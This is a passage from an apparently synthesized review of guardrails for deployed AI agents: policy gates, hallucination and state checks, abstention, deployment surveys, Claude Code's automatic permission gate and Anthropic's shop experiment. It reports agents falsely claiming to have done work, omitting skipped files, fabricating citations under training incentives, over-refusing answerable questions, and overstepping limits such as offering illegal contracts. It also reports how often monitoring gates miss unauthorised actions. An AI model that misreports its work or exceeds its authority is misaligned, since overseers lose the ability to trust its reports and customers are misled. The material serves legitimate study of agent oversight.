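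For Claude Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and two of 429 successes into failures, a net gain of 28 scenarios, or 4.8 percentage points. Random variation between runs should cause about as many new failures as new successes, so it is unlikely to explain this result. The checks may have wrongly blocked more than two calls, because an agent can often recover from a false block.

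The check for skipped tools targets the stronger models' most common failure, leaving out necessary calls. A gate can't force an agent to act, but it can delay the next call and return a message listing what the agent missed. An agent that stops too early proposes no next call, so this check would probably not catch it.

The experiment's main weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and their expected tool calls, and graded the results. It may guess the steps more accurately in scenarios it wrote than in an airline's real conversations.

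### Strict rules without an agent

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, measured a much larger trade-off for safety. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls, such as editing files and running builds. They turned a fifth of the eligible calls into misuse, for example by pointing a deletion at a file outside the workspace, and made tools fail at random. Each stricter level of guardrails added rules to the previous level.

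| Level | Violations prevented | Harmless calls blocked | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0% | 0% | 0.356 |
| Check the format of arguments | 0% | 0% | 0.356 |
| Also allow or deny whole tools | 0% | 0% | 0.356 |
| Also limit arguments, retries and cost | 60% | 6.7% | 0.133 |
| Also require approval for risky calls | 68% | 6.7% | 0.067 |

Most of the protection came from limits on what a tool call may contain. A list of allowed tools can't distinguish deleting a temporary file from deleting someone's private key. At the last level, prevention rose and the number of successful runs fell from six to three, but with 45 runs per level, neither change was statistically significant.

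The loss of success is weak evidence about agents, because no language model took part and nothing could choose another step after a denial. If a sequence contained a dangerous deletion, the gate could correctly block it and the task could still fail. The airline's agent can read the reason for a denial and do something else. The strict levels did reduce runaway retries, cutting the number of calls from 3.8 to 1.4 times the necessary minimum.

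### Why the measured effects differ

Four studies tested gates on both the airline and the online shop of τ²-bench, so the two businesses can be compared within each study.

| Study | Change in airline success | Change in shop success |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | +12.4 points | −4.7 points |
| Yu and colleagues | +8.4 points | −2.2 points |
| Sankar and colleagues, with feedback | +2.4 points | −7.9 points |
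| Kang and colleagues, GPT-5.4, all four attempts | +12.0 points | +0.9 points |

Many of these differences could individually be due to chance, but every study found a better result for the airline than for the shop. This is probably because the shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes. A gate there mostly repeats those checks, and it can add errors of its own. For example, Reddy and colleagues' shop gate had a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

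Success rates also don't capture everything a gate does. On the shop tasks, Yu and colleagues' gate cut the share of changes that broke the policy from 30.8% to 6.9%, even though success didn't rise. The benchmark counted 52 ungated runs and 11 gated runs as successes despite violations. If only successes without violations count, the gate raised the success rate from 41.0% to 47.8%. But in most of the 52 ungated runs, one confirmation covered several changes, and if the policy allows that, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points. On the airline tasks, violations fell from 66.3% of changes to 2.6%. The agent made only a third as many changes but solved more tasks, so it hadn't simply stopped working.

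A gate's benefit depends as much on how often the agent breaks the rules as on the tools. Zhang and colleagues tested the same airline gate on two models. It raised the success rate of a 235-billion-parameter model from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a newer 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy. A model's record of violations is therefore a better guide than its size to whether it needs a gate.

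A gate can also do harm when its decisions are guesses. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, the agent had to notice during ordinary conversation when something it had agreed to do later had become due. Enforcing the gate's decisions about what was due made the smaller model perform worse than it did with only the conversation.

Finally, permitted work sometimes looks like an attack. Yu and colleagues tested a banking agent that could pay only accounts the user had named or paid before. This rule lowered the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to zero. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79% to 71%, but with only 16 tasks, that drop could be chance. The rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, because an attacker's account number would reach the agent the same way. A bank could send such payments to the customer for approval.

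### Finding faulty rules before they block anyone

Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules, and many of the rules couldn't have worked. For example, the shop's policy tells the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. One draft rule blocked every tool until the agent had done this. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools the agent needed to identify the customer, so no conversation could have got past that point.

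A short program caught such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. It repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. A stronger model still wrote a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

Other rules work as written but misstate the policy. A telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before asking for payment, and the model turned this into a ban on asking for payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rules over conversations recorded without a gate. The ban would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. An airline can test its rules on old conversations in the same way before letting them block anything, although this can't show how the agent would respond to a denial. The program that checks rules against the tools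 also misses pairs of rules that each block the tool the other depends on, because it examines one rule at a time.

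## Guardrails against hallucinated facts and claims

The airline's agent can still promise a forbidden refund even if a gate on the cancellation tool can stop it from making one. To catch a false promise, a guardrail has to compare the agent's words with a source, such as the policy or the booking database. This works well when a program can make the comparison, and less well when a language model has to judge whether a text supports a claim.

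### Three kinds of hallucination

Suppose the customer with the uninsured economy ticket asks for a refund, and the agent replies: "Economy tickets are refundable for seven days after booking. I have cancelled your reservation and refunded $300." The airline has no seven-day rule, so the agent has given the customer false information. It has also reported work it didn't do, because it never called the cancellation tool. Agents can also pass an invented identifier or argument to a tool.

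The table shows how five defences would deal with this reply.

| Defence | What it compares | Invented rule | False refund report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim check | Each claim with the policy and tool results | Caught if the judge notices that no clause supports it | Caught if the judge reads the tool results |
| Identifier lookup | Identifiers in tool calls with the database | Missed, because the reservation is real | Missed |
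| Logic check | The stated rule with a formal version of the policy | Caught if both translations are right | Missed |
| Abstention | The model's confidence with a threshold | Caught only if the model is unsure | Caught only if the model is unsure |
| State check | Reported actions with the tool log and database | Missed | Caught |

If the agent had really made the refund, its report would be true and the state check would pass it.

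### Why models still guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and scoring reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Models first learn to predict text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern they could learn. The 2026 version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proves that, in a simplified setting, a model's error rate on such facts after this first stage is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% wrong.

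Later training could correct this, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more of them correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gets far more wrong, over three-quarters of the total.

This argument applies best to an agent that lacks the refund policy, but models also add unsupported claims when they have the source in their context. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a test by the company Vectara in which models summarise a document. The latest models from four leading developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for the older GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

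Training can reward false reports in the same way. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a training task in which a tool rejected an agent's attempt to deliver some audio clips. In one run the agent admitted the failure, and in another it claimed to have delivered the clips. Both runs later completed the delivery and earned the full reward, because the automatic check covered only the final state.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive explanation on open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. This fits the idea that models learn to look well sourced, but Naboulsi notes that ordinary instruction-following could also explain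 it.

### Checking each claim against a source

A claim-by-claim check, also called a grounding check, works like this:

1. A model splits the reply into separate claims and ignores sentences that state no fact, such as an apology.
2. For each claim, the harness finds the relevant policy passages and tool results.
3. One or more models judge whether these sources support the claim.
4. The harness sends the reply if every claim has support, and otherwise holds it.

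The reliability of a check depends on which sources it accepts as support. *TEA-Bench* (2026), which tests emotional-support agents, accepts a claim if either a tool result or the user's own earlier words support it. This rule is reasonable when a user describes her feelings, but it would let the airline's check accept a claim that she is insured because she said so.

The main test set for these checks is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The usual score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Hobbs and Hinson's system asks up to three models about each claim and counts a contradiction only when two agree. It scored 79.5%, level with the best single model.

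Two of the three models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, either model would catch about 34 of them but wrongly flag about 105 supported claims, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

Real false-alarm rates may be lower than those calculated from labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had people review 25 flags that its labels counted as false alarms, and none actually was one. In most cases, the judge had found a different error in the same answer or the label was wrong.

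An invented rule is harder to catch than a misquoted one. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) had seven models check legal claims against full court opinions. One of them, GLM-4.7, wrongly accepted 1.2% of claims that the opinion contradicted but 9.6% of claims that it didn't mention. If the airline's policy lists the grounds for a refund without ruling out others, the seven-day rule is absent from the policy but doesn't contradict it. Adding a sentence that no other refunds are allowed would make the rule contradict the policy, which should make it easier to catch.

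Hallucinations are harder to detect in agents' records than in ordinary text. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted hallucinations in agents' plans, tool calls and interpretations of tool results, and asked 14 models to find them. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, compared with about 84% for the best model on factual passages. A model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 50%.

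Even a grounding check that works perfectly can approve a false claim. If the search returns an old policy that did have a seven-day rule, the source supports the agent's statement. A judge without a source may make the same factual mistake as the agent. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found this weakness when it compared a judge without tools with a program that looked values up in reference data. The program caught more errors wherever it could reliably extract the claim from the text, while the judge was precise on claims that were hard to extract.

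### Looking up identifiers before use

Before a tool runs, the harness can test each identifier in the call:

1. It checks that the reservation number appears in the customer's message or in an earlier tool result.
2. It looks up the number in the database and checks that the booking belongs to this customer.
3. If either check fails, the harness blocks the call and tells the agent to ask for the number or search by name.

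*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) recommends a stricter design in which the interface accepts identifiers only from the user's input or from a resolver, a program that turns a description such as "my flight on Friday" into a record. The agent then cannot pass an invented identifier to a tool, so this defence doesn't depend on how often invented identifiers are detected. However, if the customer has two reservations, the agent can still pass the real identifier of the wrong one, and every check above will succeed.

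Lookups are also less exact when there is no unique key. To confirm that certain papers didn't exist, Naboulsi compared their titles with several databases and then measured similarity in meaning. The similarity test recognised all 30 known near-duplicates, but it also matched three of six pairs of related but different papers. These false matches were safe in the study because they only led to discarding some usable questions, but in an airline, a loose match on a passenger's name could open someone else's booking.

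A lookup can also cause false alarms. When web search worked poorly, Naboulsi's automated judge failed to confirm works that did exist and counted them as fabricated. The harness should therefore treat "no such booking" and "the database didn't answer" as different results.

Amounts and dates need a different test, because they have no record of their own. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers based on tool output, separates values that the agent misread from values that appear nowhere in the output. To check a $300 refund, the harness would have to compare the amount with the fare in this customer's booking, since $300 may well be the fare in someone else's.

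### Checking an answer with formal logic

A logic check translates both the policy and the agent's statement into formulas, which a solver can compare. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) uses this approach for chatbot answers, with a solver called Z3. For the invented refund rule, it would go as follows:

1. Before deployment, a model or a person translates the policy. An economy ticket is refundable exactly when the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, or the airline cancelled the flight, or she has insurance and a covered reason.
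2. When the agent replies, a model translates its claim: if a ticket is economy and at most seven days old, it is refundable.
3. The solver searches for a ticket that fits the policy but breaks the claim.
4. It finds one, an uninsured economy ticket booked three days ago for a flight that is still running. The policy therefore doesn't imply the claim, and the harness holds the reply.

The word "exactly" in the first step rules out refunds in all other cases. If the translated policy only lists cases where refunds are allowed, the seven-day rule does not contradict it. A solver that checks only for contradictions would then accept the rule, while one that checks whether the policy implies the claim would still reject it.

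Although the solver's reasoning is reliable, the translations are often wrong. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tested 3,000 language-model translations of a hard set of texts, and only 692 (23%) matched the reference. Another 1,288 were malformed, which a program would detect, but the remaining 1,020 were well formed and wrong. On three other sets, between 66% and 74% of translations matched.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) found a similar weakness when checking whether outputs followed instructions. Its solver-based checker had far fewer misses and false alarms than checkers that relied on a language model alone. Twelve of the solver-based checker's 18 false alarms occurred because GPT-4.1 misjudged a condition that depended on meaning.

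An operator can reduce the risk by translating the policy in advance and having people review the translation. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes each rule as a formal specification and then as a program, and a computer-checked proof shows that the two agree. Like LeanGuard's proof, this one doesn't show that the specification matches the original prose. Each new reply also needs its own translation, which people can't review in advance because the reply is written while the customer waits.

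### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

How confident an agent should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining is worth 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, answering is better than abstaining when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L/(1 + L).

If a false refund promise does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

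One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question twice. Kalai and colleagues had four models independently answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions two times. Each model then compared its two answers, and the system abstained if they disagreed. The table shows the effect, with error rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
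| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% |

The method removed between a third and two-thirds of wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. It would catch the invented seven-day rule if the agent gave a different period the second time, but not if the agent repeated seven days.

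Kalai and colleagues also propose telling the model how its answers will be scored, so that it can apply the threshold itself. Their four models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this proposal on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent is using its confidence to decide when to answer.

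The harness can apply the threshold instead, using a confidence score that the operator has calibrated on questions with known answers. In Moon's tests, this method did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. But when the score was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another, it did worse than the line at a threshold of 75%. The airline would have to calibrate on its own customers' questions, and again when those questions change.

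If an agent declines some requests, a limit on errors across all requests allows a higher error rate among the answers it gives. Zhang points out that if the limit is 5% and the agent answers only half of the requests, up to 10% of its answers can be wrong.

Telling an agent to abstain when it lacks evidence can also suppress correct answers. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), this instruction eliminated GPT-4o's hallucinations but made it refuse 10% of the questions it could have answered. The test is small and the model old, but an airline should still measure how often its agent refuses answerable questions.

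### Comparing the agent's report with the record

A state check extracts each action the reply reports, here a cancellation and a $300 refund. It then looks for a successful tool call for each action and reads the booking record. It finds no evidence of either action, so the harness holds the reply. Where possible, the harness can write the confirmation from the record instead of leaving it to the agent, which could misreport what happened.

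*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench. The agent's last message claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the shop failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani identified these cases by looking for phrases such as "successfully" in runs that left the database in the wrong state. This method would also count an agent that made a forbidden cancellation and truthfully reported it, so some of these cases may be policy errors rather than false claims. However, people who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

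Language models were poor at spotting the false reports. The best of five models used as judges ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier trained on word patterns did so 83% of the time. When each could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the judge found 13%, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The judges treated confident wording as evidence that the agent had done the work.

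These judges were models from 2025 or earlier. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra, in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They tested it on 2,356 claims from a set of 435 reports from real programming sessions. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

| GPT-6 Astra's instructions | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged |
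|---|---|---|
| Find any unfaithful claims | 60% | 4.2% |
| Compare each claim with the work records, using a guide to common errors | 87% | 2.2% |

The newer model may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the tasks and labels differ too. In one false alarm, the detector flagged a report that installing some packages had created a file, because no later step confirmed it, even though the command normally creates that file.

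A state check has to match the booking, amount and time in the agent's claim, because a successful result in the log may belong to a different action. In Yang and colleagues' study, one agent pushed a fix and reported the service as "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for the previous version, and the new one hadn't started.

An agent can also mislead without making any false claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents using 12 models by asking them to review every file in a project. The agents skipped at least one file in 68% of runs. In 53% of these incomplete runs they claimed a full review, and in another 28% they didn't mention the skipped files. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only eight of 100 runs but didn't mention the skipped files in 54.

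A check on the agent's claims can't catch such omissions. If a customer asks the airline to cancel two bookings, and the agent cancels one and writes "I have cancelled your booking", the sentence is true but the second booking is still active. To catch this, the harness would have to compare the log with the original request. False claims can also hide real failures. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

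### Remedies outside the model

Zhang argues that several failures usually put down to the model's accuracy need different remedies in the surrounding system. In his main example, a user asks how many accounts were reachable from a certain account during March. The database finds 343 but returns only the first 100 rows, and the agent answers "100". The right fix depends on the cause:

- If the database didn't report the total, no model could have known it, and the database has to start reporting it.
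- If the database reported the total but the agent ignored it, a gate should compare the answer with the total before the user sees it.
- If "during March" could refer either to when the contacts happened or to when someone recorded them, the agent should ask.
- If someone corrects the data later, the system should mark the saved answer as possibly out of date.

A program can also work out which claims an incomplete result supports. Suppose 12 of the 100 visible rows meet some further condition. Any number of the other 243 rows might also meet it, so the true number is between 12 and 255. The gate should block the answer "12" but allow "at least 12".

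Zhang's paper bases its argument on selected studies and doesn't test a complete system. In one cited study, which supports the paper's central point well, models often read the facts correctly but then chose the wrong action. When code chose the action from the models' own answers about the facts, accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%. That study didn't cover agents working with databases.

These remedies can't establish what the user meant or whether the database is accurate. If a clerk has recorded insurance that a customer never bought, the agent's statement that the customer is insured will pass both a claim check and a state check. Zhang also warns against stacking language models as checkers, because they can make the same errors, and recommends deterministic checks wherever possible.

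### What the customer receives instead

Blocking a reply that contains a hallucination leaves the customer without an answer, and strict checks can often flag correct replies too. If a checker accepts 89% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a completely correct reply with five claims has a 44% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.89⁵). Blocking the whole reply each time would make the agent much less useful.

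The harness can first return the claim to the agent, explain why it was flagged, and ask for a correction. A lookup is especially useful because it supplies the right value, whereas a judge may only report that something is wrong. In the example, the harness could give the agent the actual cancellation clause or quote it to the customer directly. If the second attempt also fails, a staff member should take over.

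When an agent falsely claims to have done something, such as cancelling a customer's booking, deleting the claim isn't enough, because the customer may still believe it. The agent has to tell her that the booking is still active and that she won't get a refund. If the cancellation did go through and only the stated reason was false, withholding the reply would leave her unaware that she no longer has a seat.

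## What surveys and operating records show about deployed agents

Passing a difficult case to an employee helps only if they have time to look at it properly. Surveys and records of use show how companies divide work between agents and people, and how carefully people check what agents propose. Much of this evidence comes from companies describing their own projects or products.

### Limits on deployed agents

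For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or in a pilot. The study's three best-known figures come from different groups of people.

| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
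| The team uses an off-the-shelf model without further training | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| People check whether the agent's output is correct | 74% | 31 survey respondents |

Of 31 answers, 74% included human evaluation and 52% included LLM judges. Respondents could choose several methods, so the paper's summary overstates the result by reporting that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation. With so few answers, the margin of error for the 74% runs from about 57% to 86%.

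Nearly half of the systems (47%) take fewer than five steps before a person intervenes. Short runs give errors less chance to build up.

The interviewed teams also restrict what an agent can do within those steps:

- **Read-only access:** six teams don't let their agents change anything. One agent diagnoses outages and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out.
- **Sandboxes:** three teams keep their agents away from live systems. One agent rewrites and tests code in a mirrored copy, and the changes go live only after they pass software checks.
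- **Wrapper interfaces:** one team built its own layer of simplified functions around its production tools, and the agent can use only that layer.
- **User permissions:** one team gives its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but the agent can get around these when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.
- **Fixed sequences:** 16 of the 20 teams set the order of work in advance. An insurance agent, for example, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model decides only how to complete each step.

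Most of these limits contain the damage from mistakes but don't prevent them. With read-only access, the airline's agent could still misread the cancellation rule, but it could only draft a refund for an employee to approve.

Such reviews take time, but two-thirds of the deployed agents are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond. Some teams also reduce the work by having an LLM judge score each output. Experts then review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest.

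Deployed agents can still need considerable human review. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes agents that help run Tencent's recommendation systems, reports 40 to 80 hours of review a month for each business line. Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, possibly because the second system's confidence scores were better at identifying its mistakes.

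### When a newer model breaks the workflow

Some teams keep running an old model after a better one comes out because they have fitted their prompts, harness and tests to the old model's behavior. For example, the airline's harness might read the agent's decision from the last line of its reply, where the old model always writes "refuse" or "cancel". If a newer model adds an explanation after the decision, the harness can no longer read the decision, even if the new model makes better decisions.

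Pan and colleagues describe teams that run old models alongside new ones for this reason, but don't say how common the practice is. Few teams train their own versions of a model, partly because they would have to repeat the training for each new release.

A team could find such problems by running the new model on a fixed set of tasks before switching. But 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no such set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. Those 15 teams may not learn that an upgrade has broken something until it has affected users.

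### What surviving projects can't show

Pan and colleagues recruited participants mainly through professional networks, social media and events on AI agents, several of them connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies could decline to take part. The researchers therefore advise against treating their percentages as estimates for all deployed agents.

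A larger problem is that the main results leave out projects that failed before reaching a pilot. Suppose 200 teams build agents and 100 of the agents survive. If 70 of the survivors have a 10-step limit, either of these histories could explain it:

- 140 teams set the limit and 60 didn't, and half of each group survived. The limit made no difference.
- 100 teams set the limit, and 70 of them survived. Of the 100 that didn't, only 30 survived. Teams with the limit did more than twice as well.

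A survey that covers only surviving projects finds 70% in both cases. Pan and colleagues also collected answers about prototypes and research systems, which tend to take more steps without human intervention. This fits their view that teams tighten the limits before launch, but prototypes are not the same as failed projects, and the study didn't follow individual projects over time.

Most teams also do not know whether an agent was the best choice, because only 39% had compared theirs with an alternative such as existing software or human staff. Of those who had, 83% preferred the agent, but a team that preferred the alternative would probably not have deployed an agent.

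### Whether autonomy has grown since 2025

None of the 2026 surveys below repeats the question about steps, so they can't show whether the 10-step limit has loosened. They do show that many more people use agents and that most still keep some control over them.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 59% used agents at work in April 2026, up from 31% in 2025. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The 2025 and 2026 surveys had different respondents, which may account for some of the growth. In 2026, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems.

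*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rated the most autonomous production use in each of 12 companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven companies were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents did bounded jobs such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and people or tests checked the output before anyone used it.

Security testers have delegated more to models. *Beyond Automation* (2026) surveyed penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in computer systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Of the 159 who used language models, 60 mainly gave the model a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps. Of those 60, 46 (76.7%) still had to intervene at times, as did 86.8% of all 159 users.

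Many software practitioners now check an agent's work at the end instead of at every step. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of respondents said they checked the result once the agent had finished, 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. A final check can catch faulty code before release, but it comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

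Records from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also suggest that autonomy is growing, but mostly in unusually long runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes by January 2026.

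### How people approve and interrupt

Users of Claude Code give it more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each action, and step in when something goes wrong.

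That is plausible, but there are other explanations. People who distrust the agent may stop using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. And a user who is asked to approve each action can redirect the agent by rejecting one instead of interrupting.

Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower.

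Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of its permission requests but rejected 39% of its proposed plans. Most permission requests are harmless and a careful user would approve those too, so the 97% rate alone doesn't prove approval fatigue.

Better evidence comes from the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

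A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An automatic check therefore often covers actions that nobody was reviewing.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends asking people for decisions only at certain points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing these requirements as an agent proves reliable. The airline could let its agent change seats freely but require approval for large refunds.

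### Automatic approval in coding agents

In August 2026, Anthropic began making its automatic check the default in Claude Code, first on individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended the default to every plan. The check is the two-stage gate with a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%.

The false-block rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The miss rate comes from a separate sample of only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. That sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the gate may miss more often.

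In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change isn't permission to overwrite the project's history.

Such requests are hard for the gate because they leave the limits of the task unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the gate on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a cluster where some belonged to other people. It missed 81% of unauthorised changes and blocked 20% of authorised ones. Over a third of all the changes were of a kind the gate doesn't inspect, but it also missed 70% of the unauthorised changes it did inspect. Ji and colleagues caution that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be difficult. Anthropic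 has since given the gate more information.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret, partly because it covers only sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. If the system flagged, for example, 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all automatic ones, then flagged sessions with such harm would make up 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of automatic ones, reversing the order. Users also choose which mode to use, and may choose differently for risky work.

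*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes the experience of three companies. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked call. The article treats this as evidence that the gate is useful, but false blocks alone could produce that figure. If the gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 such calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block. Checking whether the blocks were correct is therefore more informative than counting them.

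The same companies don't rely on the gate for everything. One Gusto engineer checks every call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews comments on other people's code himself before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has stopped the gate from approving emails and chat messages. Anthropic also says the gate doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

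Anthropic also commissioned an outside company to test the gate against planted instructions, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent models. The developer Simon Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

### A shop run by an agent

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent had to find suppliers, set prices and manage stock. In the first phase, the shop lost money, partly because staff persuaded the agent to sell items, especially tungsten cubes, below cost.

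By the end of the second phase, weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Several things had changed:

- Before quoting a price or delivery time, the agent now had to check both with its research tools. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic.
- The inventory system always showed the agent what it had paid for each item.
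- New tools let it compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before placing an order.
- A second agent took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts.
- A "CEO" agent set sales targets and approved financial decisions.

Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes, though they were only prompt instructions, which the agent could skip. The payment restriction was stricter because the agent couldn't buy anything without going through a person.

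The CEO agent helped little. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, so it could miss the same errors.

The experiment can't show how much the procedures contributed, because other things changed during the second phase too. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with newer models and kept changing the set-up, and its staff grew tired of asking for discounts. There was also no second shop run under the old arrangement for comparison.

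The agents also made mistakes that their procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times, would not have caught. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee intervened. The shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire, offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs has since given agents more responsibility. Fortune (2026) describes a café and a San Francisco store where a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing and customers. The store's agent hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

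### American Express's design for enforcing step order

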